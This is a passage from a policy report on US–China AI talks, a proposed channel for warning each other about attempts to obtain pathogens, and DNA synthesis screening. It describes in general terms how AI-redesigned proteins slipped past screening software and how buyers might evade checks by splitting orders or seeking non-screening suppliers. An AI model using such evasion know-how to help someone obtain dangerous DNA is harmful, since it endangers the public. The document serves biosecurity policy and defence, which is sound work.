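The talks also keep people in contact when official relations fail. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and CACDA met at the centre with the Chinese state agency that runs it. The two organisations do not appear to have announced another biosecurity meeting since their February statement, although NTI says they will continue that dialogue. Yassif, who signed the statement for NTI, has since left her post there, so someone else may have to rebuild part of the working relationship.

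Hass says that these dialogues progress unevenly, with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. That may be true, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because the hosts can always say that the advance is still to come. A fairer test is whether officials use the material when they have the chance. The renewed government dialogue gives them one, and the fourth and sixth points of the February statement are short enough to copy into an agenda. Before that dialogue's launch, Hass said he expected cyber threats to receive the most attention. Edelman had heard serious concern about AI and biology from Chinese participants, but thought it would be "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive.

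## The official US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed on a standing dialogue and on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December it was unclear whether either was working, and neither government had said what would count as an incident.

### From Geneva to Beijing

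Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks at a summit in California in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by Yang Tao, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government announced a second meeting.

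The choice of delegates was part of the problem. American specialists in AI risk could not relax export controls, and Chinese diplomats were poorly placed to explain how a company in Beijing tests its models, so each side raised matters that the other could not settle. The delegations also had no shared task, such as writing a common definition, to give them a reason to meet again. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president in January 2025.

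Interest in the dialogue revived after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks at their Beijing summit in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", but did not say what either country would have to do under it. Two months later the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

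### The September agreement

Bessent became the lead American negotiator on AI, with Vice Premier He Lifeng as his counterpart. Both men also run the trade negotiations. On 9 September, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, Bessent and He discussed AI during trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes these exchanges as candid and constructive. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

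Trump and Xi approved the result in Washington a few days later. The table compares the White House's account, which Stan quotes, with the Chinese foreign ministry's, which appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
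| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The accounts are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

The governments differed more over where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it was changing its position, since the new arrangement seemed closer to the limited focus on safety and warnings that the United States prefers. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*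 (2026) records that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated China's support for the UN and said it was also willing to talk to the United States.

This difference need not prevent cooperation on biological misuse. Two governments can warn each other about a suspicious customer without a global institution. But they would need other countries' help to close gaps among DNA suppliers elsewhere, and the American position makes that harder.

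### The November speech and summit

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and said they were setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences.

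When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained their contents or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, so the announcement was at least a change of tone.

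Whether the dialogue has formally met depends partly on whether the talks between Bessent and He count. Both governments referred in September to the "next" exchange, which implies that those talks were the first. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says so directly. But the talks took place before the presidents established the dialogue, and they were part of a trade negotiation.

UDN also reported that the governments had confirmed a round of talks for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next exchange only as due that month. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cited a South China Morning Post report that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. A private session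 may have taken place, but no formal round is confirmed to have taken place since the September agreement.

### What officials have said about biological weapons

The clearest American statement is a paraphrase of Bessent in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Its article *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he said future discussions could cover protocols for critical threats, including the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. His exact words are uncertain, and "could" leaves open whether the United States had put biology on the agenda or Bessent was only giving examples.

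His quoted remarks are less specific. In May he referred to "nonstate actors" without naming a weapon. Neither the Straits Times account of his November speech nor Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) mentions biology. Trump's phrase "joint guardrails" is too broad to show whether it covers biology.

Chinese officials have said even less about biological risks. The foreign ministry's September text refers only to "risks and benefits". Guo's answer of 28 September, reported in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (吴 and 冯, 2026), does not mention biological weapons, and neither does the published summary of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), however, Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University scholar who was not speaking for the government, listed biological risks among the dangers the two countries share, alongside AI-assisted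 cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents.

China recognizes the danger of biological weapons in its own AI safety framework, although the published agreement on the dialogue does not mention them. The omission may mean little, because summit texts are usually short and "risks" is broad enough to include biology. Officials could therefore raise the subject without a new mandate from their presidents, but nothing in the agreement obliges them to.

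### Designing a biological notice

The incident channel could be useful sooner than the dialogue because it requires the two governments to agree on a procedure rather than a policy. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the summit, said the channel's value would depend on how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly what should happen after an alert. Sun wants the governments to name responsible departments and decide which incidents require notification. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI research institute, told the Hong Kong forum covered by The Free Press Journal that the governments should first align their definitions of AI accidents.

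Defining an AI incident is a problem in biology in a way that it is not for cyberattacks. A DNA supplier that receives a dangerous order usually cannot tell whether the customer used AI to plan it. If the channel accepted only confirmed AI incidents, it would exclude many warnings that could stop an attack. The governments could solve this by requiring notification of any credible attempt to obtain a dangerous pathogen, even without evidence of AI use.

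They would also need a threshold, because honest researchers often place unusual orders and ask chatbots alarming questions. The rules below are one workable version.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | The case involves an agent that both countries control, the person's identity or stated purpose has failed a check, and there is a link to the other country |
| Who sends it? | A government duty office that is open at all hours, after a company has reported the case to its own authorities |
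| What does it contain? | The type of agent, the dates, the customer's contact details, what the company has done so far, and what help the sender wants |
| How soon? | Within 24 hours of the sender judging the case credible, or immediately if the material has already shipped |
| What may the receiver do? | Investigate, warn its own suppliers and protect the public, but not publish the notice or pass it on for other purposes without consent |

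All three parts of the trigger matter. Without the requirement of a failed check, American officials might report every Chinese virologist whose work sounded dangerous. The chikungunya researchers in Anthropic's report had an identifiable project at a known institute, so a notice about them would have been a complaint about Chinese policy, which diplomats can raise elsewhere. The channel would work better if it dealt with people whom neither government can identify or vouch for.

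Bessent and He are senior enough to create the channel but are the wrong people to operate it, because a finance ministry has no reason to keep a biologist on duty around the clock. The US government already advises DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders to the FBI. China's Ministry of Public Security would be a natural counterpart, with health officials on call in both countries. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval, so a Chinese supplier would have to go through Beijing before sharing such data with the FBI.

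A notice should leave out the full genetic sequence and any explanation of how the screening software caught the order. The receiver can find the customer without these details, and either could help someone avoid the next check. No rule can guarantee that the receiving government's intelligence services will not read the notice, so the sender should include only information it could accept them having.

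### A suspicious order from abroad

Suppose a supplier in Boston receives an order from someone who claims to work at a hospital in Chengdu. Part of the order matches a virus that both countries control. The supplier calls the hospital, which has never heard of the customer, so the supplier holds the order and reports it to the FBI.

By that evening the FBI has asked other American suppliers whether they have received similar requests, and one has. The American duty office now considers the case credible and sends Beijing a written notice with the customer's name, email and delivery address. The office says that no material has shipped and asks the Chinese side to identify the customer and alert its own suppliers. It makes no claim about who is behind the order. The Chinese office acknowledges the notice within an hour, before it knows anything about the case.

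By Wednesday the Chinese police might have found that the buyer was a graduate student who falsely claimed to work at a hospital because the supplier did not sell to individuals. The Chinese office would report this, and the FBI would tell the supplier to refuse the order and would then close the case. Handling a false alarm like this would take few resources and would give both offices practice.

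The police might instead find an empty flat. Each government would then warn its own suppliers, because the customer could try again under another name. If the customer had paid from an account in a third country, the two governments would also have to decide who should contact that country.

The hardest case would be an address that belonged to a military institute. China could answer that the order was lawful defensive research, refuse to answer, or say falsely that it could not find the customer. The United States would have no way to check. It would still have stopped the order, but American officials would suspect a weapons programme, and Chinese officials might suspect that the notice was a way to spy on them. A rule that lets the receiving country reply "lawful, no further details" would preserve the channel but would not remove the suspicion.

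Reversing the countries is a good test of whether the rules are fair. If a supplier in Shenzhen reported an American customer, the FBI could use the tip to open an inquiry, but it would normally need its own evidence to search a home or bring charges. Beijing might mistake the delay for a refusal to help. An American notice could lead China to arrest someone, perhaps an innocent person, without the legal protections Americans would expect. Both governments would need to explain their legal limits before the first case arose.

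Police in the two countries can already exchange information without a special channel. But in the synthetic cannabinoid case, the arrests came three months after the FBI's tip. That was fast for a drug case but would be too slow to stop someone trying to obtain a pathogen. The new channel would help mainly because both sides would have agreed in advance on deadlines and on what a notice means.

It would not help if nobody saw the warning signs. A person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record for a developer to report, and a supplier might notice them only when they order materials.

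### Lessons from military hotlines

The United States and China already have emergency lines, but Chinese officials have often not answered when American officials most wanted to reach them. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when the Americans tried a hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room.

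China's defence ministry said it declined the American defence secretary's call during the balloon dispute of February 2023 because the United States, by shooting the balloon down, had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Better equipment would not have solved this problem. American officials tend to see a hotline as a tool for crises, while China has treated contact as dependent on good relations. Chinese officers may also be unable to speak before political leaders have decided the country's position.

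The military channels were working better in late 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two navies met in Shanghai in November to review encounters at sea and in the air, and that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month. But China cancelled the maritime talks during the 2022 dispute over Taiwan, so regular meetings during a calm period are not strong evidence that someone will answer in a crisis.

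The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 are a more useful model. Their staff worked around the clock and exchanged written notices in fixed formats, mostly about routine events such as missile launches. Officials did not need to improvise messages or get a minister's approval for every reply, and they would have noticed a broken connection quickly because they exchanged messages daily. A US–China office could likewise send monthly test messages and report closed cases.

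China is also more likely to answer a biological notice than a call about a collision. In the military calls, the United States asked China to explain its own conduct, whereas a biological notice would request help with a third person. A duty officer can acknowledge the notice without conceding anything, and China has its own reasons to find someone in Chengdu who is trying to buy a virus.

That advantage would disappear if an outbreak had already begun and one government suspected the other's laboratory. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a similar problem with AI agents. If one country's agents broke into the other's infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government could show that the attack was not deliberate. A denial by telephone would also be weak evidence in a biological crisis. Genetic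 sequences and samples would be better evidence, but the receiving government might still ask what the sender had left out.

### Chips, copied models and competing aims

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. According to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped restrict China's access to chips while he was preparing to discuss shared AI risks with China.

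The summit went ahead anyway, which suggests that Xi valued the wider relationship more than a protest over this rule. But China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published four days before the rule, had already accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. If He wants to raise chips at the dialogue, his counterpart will have real influence over them. That is an improvement on Geneva, but it also means a trade dispute could more easily take over the meeting.

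Wu's examples of a possible incident include a stolen model. If the definition of an incident covered theft, American officials could use the incident channel to send notices about the distillation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and Beijing would probably treat the channel as another place where Washington makes accusations. A separate category for biological threats would help keep the duty officers out of that dispute. In November, Bessent told CNBC that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reports.

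The US government hopes to learn from the talks even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, told the event that Chow covered that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and where it is failing, and spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This gives sceptical Americans a practical reason to support dialogue, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Written notices about individual suspects would reveal less about either country's AI than an open-ended technical discussion.

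Beijing presents the dialogue as part of what it calls a relationship of strategic stability, in which disputes do not disrupt the rest of the relationship. The talks also give China the status of an equal on AI. Chinese experts have shown little interest in using the talks to slow AI down. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". A biological warning system would be compatible with that view.

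Trump's position is less clear. He has promised joint guardrails with Xi, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher who proposed a crisis hotline in January, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could name the two duty offices there and instruct them to exchange a test message without a treaty.

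## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The US–China incident channel could carry a warning about a DNA order only if a supplier had noticed something wrong with it. Suppliers find such orders through synthesis screening, which means checking the sequence and the customer before shipping. Many large companies screen voluntarily, and the NTI–CACDA statement of February 2026 called for compulsory screening. In November the United States made screening a condition of federal research funding. China still relies on voluntary screening by its companies.

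IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress in Washington, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which governments could intervene, such as sales of laboratory equipment, and finds none as promising. Engineering a dangerous virus almost always requires synthetic DNA, and relatively few companies make it in gene-length pieces. A DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, also reveals something about the buyer's purpose. But screening covers only one route to a pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on new American rules for synthetic DNA, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch.

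### How a supplier checks an order

A customer usually submits the sequence through the supplier's website. Software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches and the customer's account is in order, the supplier makes and ships the DNA.

A match does not prove that an order is dangerous, because harmful organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. Specialists have disagreed about how much of this judgment to leave to software. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, US government guidance from 2010 relied on the closest match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group formed in 2009, instead had a person read the whole list of matches. The government's method was easier to standardise, but a human reviewer could notice a worrying match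 lower down.

The reviewer then checks the customer. According to the Center for Health Security's summary of the 2024 American framework, suppliers had to confirm that the person ordering belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the DNA. They also had to check that the institution legally existed and had a reason to use such material. A virologist who has published on the virus and whose university confirms the project will probably receive the DNA. A new company with no visible laboratory should face more questions, and the supplier should refuse the order if the answers are unconvincing. The supplier can also report the customer to the authorities, and its records could later help investigators trace the DNA.

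Checking sequences costs little, since free software exists, but checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Even so, screening delays some orders and causes suppliers to lose others. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, warns that under the voluntary arrangement, a supplier that skips the checks may win the orders that careful companies turn away.

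The public gains much more from screening than the supplier does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, estimated that each £1 spent on compulsory screening in the UK would avoid £3.50 in pandemic losses. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. But they help explain why responsible suppliers have asked for regulation, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

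### The Microsoft study of redesigned proteins

Software that compares orders with known threats can miss an unfamiliar one. AI design tools can give a protein a new-looking sequence while keeping its shape, and possibly its effect, much the same. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants, the team reported in *Science* in October 2025.

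The researchers treated the gap like a flaw in computer security, telling the software's developers in confidence and delaying publication while the developers worked on repairs. Afterwards, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team placed its most sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which decides who may see it.

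Nobody made the proteins for this study, so it shows which designs the software missed, but not how many would have been harmful. Toxins also cannot spread from person to person as viruses can. However, later tests found further weaknesses. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated programs varied in how well they detected redesigned proteins from short pieces of sequence. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) adds that many current screening methods may need more repairs now that AI agents can carry out complex tasks.

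A fixed list of forbidden sequences would therefore be a poor basis for a US–China standard. The two countries would need a way to send fixes for screening software to suppliers on both sides without publishing the flaws. The Microsoft team did this among a small group of companies and specialists who trusted each other. Rival governments would find it harder, because a list of what the software misses is useful to anyone who wants to get around it.

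### The American policy of November 2026

The United States issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan for suppliers to check sequences of at least 200 bases, the chemical units that make up DNA, from April 2025, and sequences of at least 50 bases from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days.

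They took 18 months. The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

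- screen orders of 50 or more bases with software that the government has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The government is phasing in these rules over 340 days, so they take full effect in October 2027, a year after the Biden framework would have reached the same 50-base threshold. The delay is a drawback, but the new policy has much stronger enforcement. Under the old one, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, will write the technical standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers with simulated dangerous orders.

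Buyers also face penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False statements could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. According to 王, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. He also noted that NIST has to do a great deal of work quickly without assured funding.

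The policy is limited because a would-be attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Private companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers. According to NTI, certified suppliers are not required to screen private customers either, though many may find it simpler to screen everyone. The policy also does not cover the estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens that has no federal funding.

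### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Congress could close that gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the bill provides for audits and simulated attacks and covers every supplier that sells to American customers. A Chinese company would therefore have to screen an order from a private laboratory in Boston.

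A narrower House bill, which August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan introduced in August, keeps compulsory screening but drops the testing programme. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and also cover sales by American suppliers to customers abroad. It hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

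Compulsory screening has unusually wide support. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biologists and former officials in calling for it in a June 2026 letter, and several large suppliers back the Senate bill. But Congress has not yet passed a law. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, point to how few laws Congress passes and to disputes over which committee should be in charge. Until a law passes, American negotiators would be asking China to regulate its whole market when the United States has regulated only part of its own.

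### Chinese law and voluntary screening

China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 gives the government authority in this area but does not explicitly require anyone to screen DNA orders. Article 63, which ChinaTalk quotes in translation, requires government departments and military bodies to monitor and investigate people who obtain, make or transfer organisms, toxins or equipment that could be used for bioterrorism. They must also take "all necessary preventative and disposal measures". Officials could use this wording to justify a screening rule, but it does not specify which sequences a supplier should check, what to ask a customer or when to refuse an order.

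Mehta and Hopkins describe China as the largest market without even national guidance on screening. Their list of foreign policies includes pending proposals in the European Union and New Zealand but nothing from China. The European proposal would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. China may therefore soon be the only one of the three largest supplier bases without any binding rule.

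Several major Chinese suppliers screen orders. A branch of the genomics company BGI joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2017, and GenScript and Tsingke Biotech are also members. They have committed to the same checks on sequences and customers as American members, which shows that Chinese companies can accept a common standard without a treaty. But the IGSC cannot inspect members as a regulator could, and it has no power over companies that do not join.

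IGSC membership is also weak evidence that a supplier's checks work. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation and ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test. IFP says specialists hotly debated the method, but that several unpublished studies support the broader finding that screening is inadequate. BGI and GenScript may do better, but their membership alone doesn't show that.

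According to ChinaTalk, China could find customer checks easier than the United States does because it already verifies the identity of most of its population. This verification would help catch false names, but it would be less useful against a real student at a real university who wanted the DNA for a bad purpose. It also would not cover foreign customers, who concern the United States most.

Neither government has been quick to regulate. *Voluntary Weapons Control* (van der Kley, 2026) suggests that states have shown limited interest because biological weapons have been ineffective on the battlefield. Mehta and Hopkins offer the more hopeful explanation that screening policies have spread through informal contact among officials, and that American officials have had less of this contact with China and India. If so, regular talks between regulators could encourage China to adopt a screening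 rule even without a formal bargain.

### China's share of the world's suppliers

ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%. IFP gives a similar figure, 33%, and specifies that it counts companies that produce gene-length DNA. Roughly 200 such companies exist worldwide, with 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

The 33% figure is therefore a share of companies, and China's share of the DNA sold could be much larger or smaller. The number of suppliers also depends on the definition used. IBBIS has mapped more than 700 providers worldwide, over three times as many as IFP counts. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that customers in the United States account for 30–40% of purchases. None of these figures measures how many dangerous orders Chinese companies would accept.

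China's share still matters a good deal if IFP is right about how protection grows as more suppliers screen orders. Its model simulates an attacker who chooses a supplier, may or may not face a check, and may try again after a refusal. In the model, screening achieves almost nothing when only a few companies do it, but protection improves quickly once 50–60% take part. IFP sets a target of more than 80%. If only American and European suppliers screened, and all of them did, coverage would reach 36%. Adding every Chinese supplier would bring it to 69%.

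Those thresholds come from a model and depend on assumptions about how attackers behave. Monrad's organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening and published the guide with IFP, so it has an interest in showing that an achievable target would be worthwhile. Still, American rules alone would not bind most of the world's suppliers, and China has more suppliers than any other country.

### What a shared baseline would contain

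ChinaTalk proposes that the two countries demonstrate cooperation by agreeing on a minimum screening standard that each would put into its own law. The standard would cover the shortest sequence suppliers must check, the kinds of pathogen or toxin that require a closer look, and the customer information suppliers must collect.

The new American threshold of 50 bases is a natural proposal for the first item. A Chinese rule that began at 200 would still be better than no rule, and the two countries could agree on a date for lowering it. For the list of pathogens, officials could start with those whose export both countries already control. They could also draw on the screening standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. Countries negotiated it together, so China would not have to adopt an American document.

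Each government would then publish a yearly report on how many orders its suppliers had screened, what share of the market took part and how many orders went to a human reviewer. A high number of reviews could reflect careful screening or poor software that produces many false alarms. The totals would be most useful when compared over several years, because a sudden fall might show that suppliers had stopped screening.

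Neutral bodies could help with the technical work. IBBIS, which is based in Switzerland so that no country would seem to control it, offers free screening software that specialists from several continents helped to develop. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a screening system that uses encryption to check an order without revealing the customer's sequence to the foundation or the foundation's list of hazards to the supplier. Chinese, American and European researchers worked on the design. A Chinese drug company might reasonably prefer this system to sending its unpublished work to an American server.

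Having headquarters in Switzerland may not be enough to make IBBIS and SecureDNA seem neutral. NTI, an American organisation, launched IBBIS, and the paper by Zakaria and colleagues, which is favourable to shared tools, has co-authors from both IBBIS and SecureDNA. China might want Chinese specialists on the governing boards, or might want to use its own software. China and the United States could accept different programs as long as each program passed the same test.

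The American policy requires verified screening services to report flagged orders directly to US authorities such as the FBI. This could bring a Chinese supplier that wanted American certification into conflict with China's Data Security Law. One solution would be for screening services to report to their own country's government.

ChinaTalk proposes that governments wait until later to exchange flagged orders. A flagged order may expose a criminal, a careless laboratory or a secret project, and governments don't like to disclose any of these. At first, each country would deal with its own suspicious customers and report only totals. The incident channel could handle rare urgent cases in the meantime, since building trust would take several years and a dangerous buyer could act sooner.

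### How 80% coverage can protect almost nobody

The yearly report would need to define coverage, because different definitions can give very different figures. Suppose a country has 100 DNA suppliers and only five screen, but those five handle 80% of all orders. Coverage is then 80% by order but 5% by supplier. The government could truthfully report 80% coverage, even though a buyer trying to avoid screening could still use any of the other 95 suppliers.

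The table extends the example on the assumption that the other 95 suppliers share the remaining orders equally and that a supplier that screens catches 90% of dangerous orders. The buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen, so picks suppliers at random. All the numbers are invented.

| Suppliers that screen | Coverage by supplier | Coverage by order | Chance of success in one try | Chance of success within three tries |
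|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 large ones | 5% | 80% | 95.5% | Over 99% |
| The 5 large ones and 75 small ones | 80% | 96% | 28% | 63% |
| The 5 large ones and 90 small ones | 95% | 99% | 14.5% | 37% |
| All 100 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 27% |

In the second row, the buyer succeeds if the chosen supplier does not screen (20%) or if it screens but misses the order (10% of 80%, or 8%), for a total of 28%. Coverage by order rises by only 16 percentage points between the first two rows, but the buyer's chance of success in a single try falls from 95.5% to 28%. Small suppliers have little effect on coverage by order, but they matter most to a buyer looking for a gap in screening.

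The last column shows the value of reporting refusals. In the second row, a buyer who can try other suppliers after a refusal has a 63% chance of success, compared with 28% if the first refusal leads to a police visit. Getting suppliers to report refusals can therefore reduce the danger more than persuading another 15 to screen, which would lower the 63% to 37%.

Even if 95 of 100 suppliers screen orders, a buyer who can identify one of the other five would succeed on the first try. IFP proposes to address this weakest-link problem by making it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers screen. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden device that helped American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had the device, because thieves could not tell which ones did.

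The comparison is helpful but has limits. Police can catch a car thief after the owner has lost only a car, but tracing an attacker after a pathogen has spread would be too late for the victims. It is also difficult to keep secret which suppliers screen, because suppliers like to advertise their screening and the American policy requires buyers to know which ones have certificates. IFP warns that a public list of careful suppliers would show attackers whom to avoid. A law covering every supplier would solve this, since buyers would have to assume that any of them might be checking.

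ChinaTalk reports that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen orders voluntarily. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 suppliers, less than 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. These claims can both be true, because the first measures capacity and the second counts suppliers. Some of the other suppliers may also screen without disclosing it, and a company's share of capacity may differ from its share of orders. A government could make the world sound much safer by quoting only the first figure than by quoting only the second.

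### Judging a rival's compliance

If China reported that its suppliers screened 80% of orders, American officials would learn that the largest companies were probably taking part, but little about whether a terrorist could buy DNA in China. The share of suppliers that screen would be more informative, but a government could inflate it by leaving out small resellers. Both countries would have to agree on who counts as a supplier, then report how many there were and how many had passed an outside test.

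Tests would also check the table's other assumption, that suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders. A company can run every order through screening software and still ship a dangerous one. NIST will send simulated orders to suppliers that want American certification. A Chinese agency could do the same, and a neutral body could design the tests so that the results are comparable.

Testing a DNA supplier is much easier than inspecting a military laboratory, because the supplier sells to outsiders. The neutral body could place orders from abroad and count the refusals without visiting the supplier. But it would need permission from both governments, since an unannounced test might look like a real attack or an attempt to embarrass the other side. It would also need domestic buyers, because a company might be stricter with foreigners than with local customers.

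The governments should exchange the results in confidence and publish only national totals. Naming the suppliers that failed would put pressure on them, but it would also direct attackers to them before they had fixed the problem. Each government could instead tell the other how many had failed and how many had since passed a second test.

### Split orders and machines in private laboratories

Even under a common standard, a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none saw enough to become suspicious. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises this concern about the new American policy, according to 王. Monrad and colleagues say that checking only gene-length orders is no longer adequate because of advances in assembling DNA. Checking shorter pieces helps, but it also produces more chance matches and more work for reviewers.

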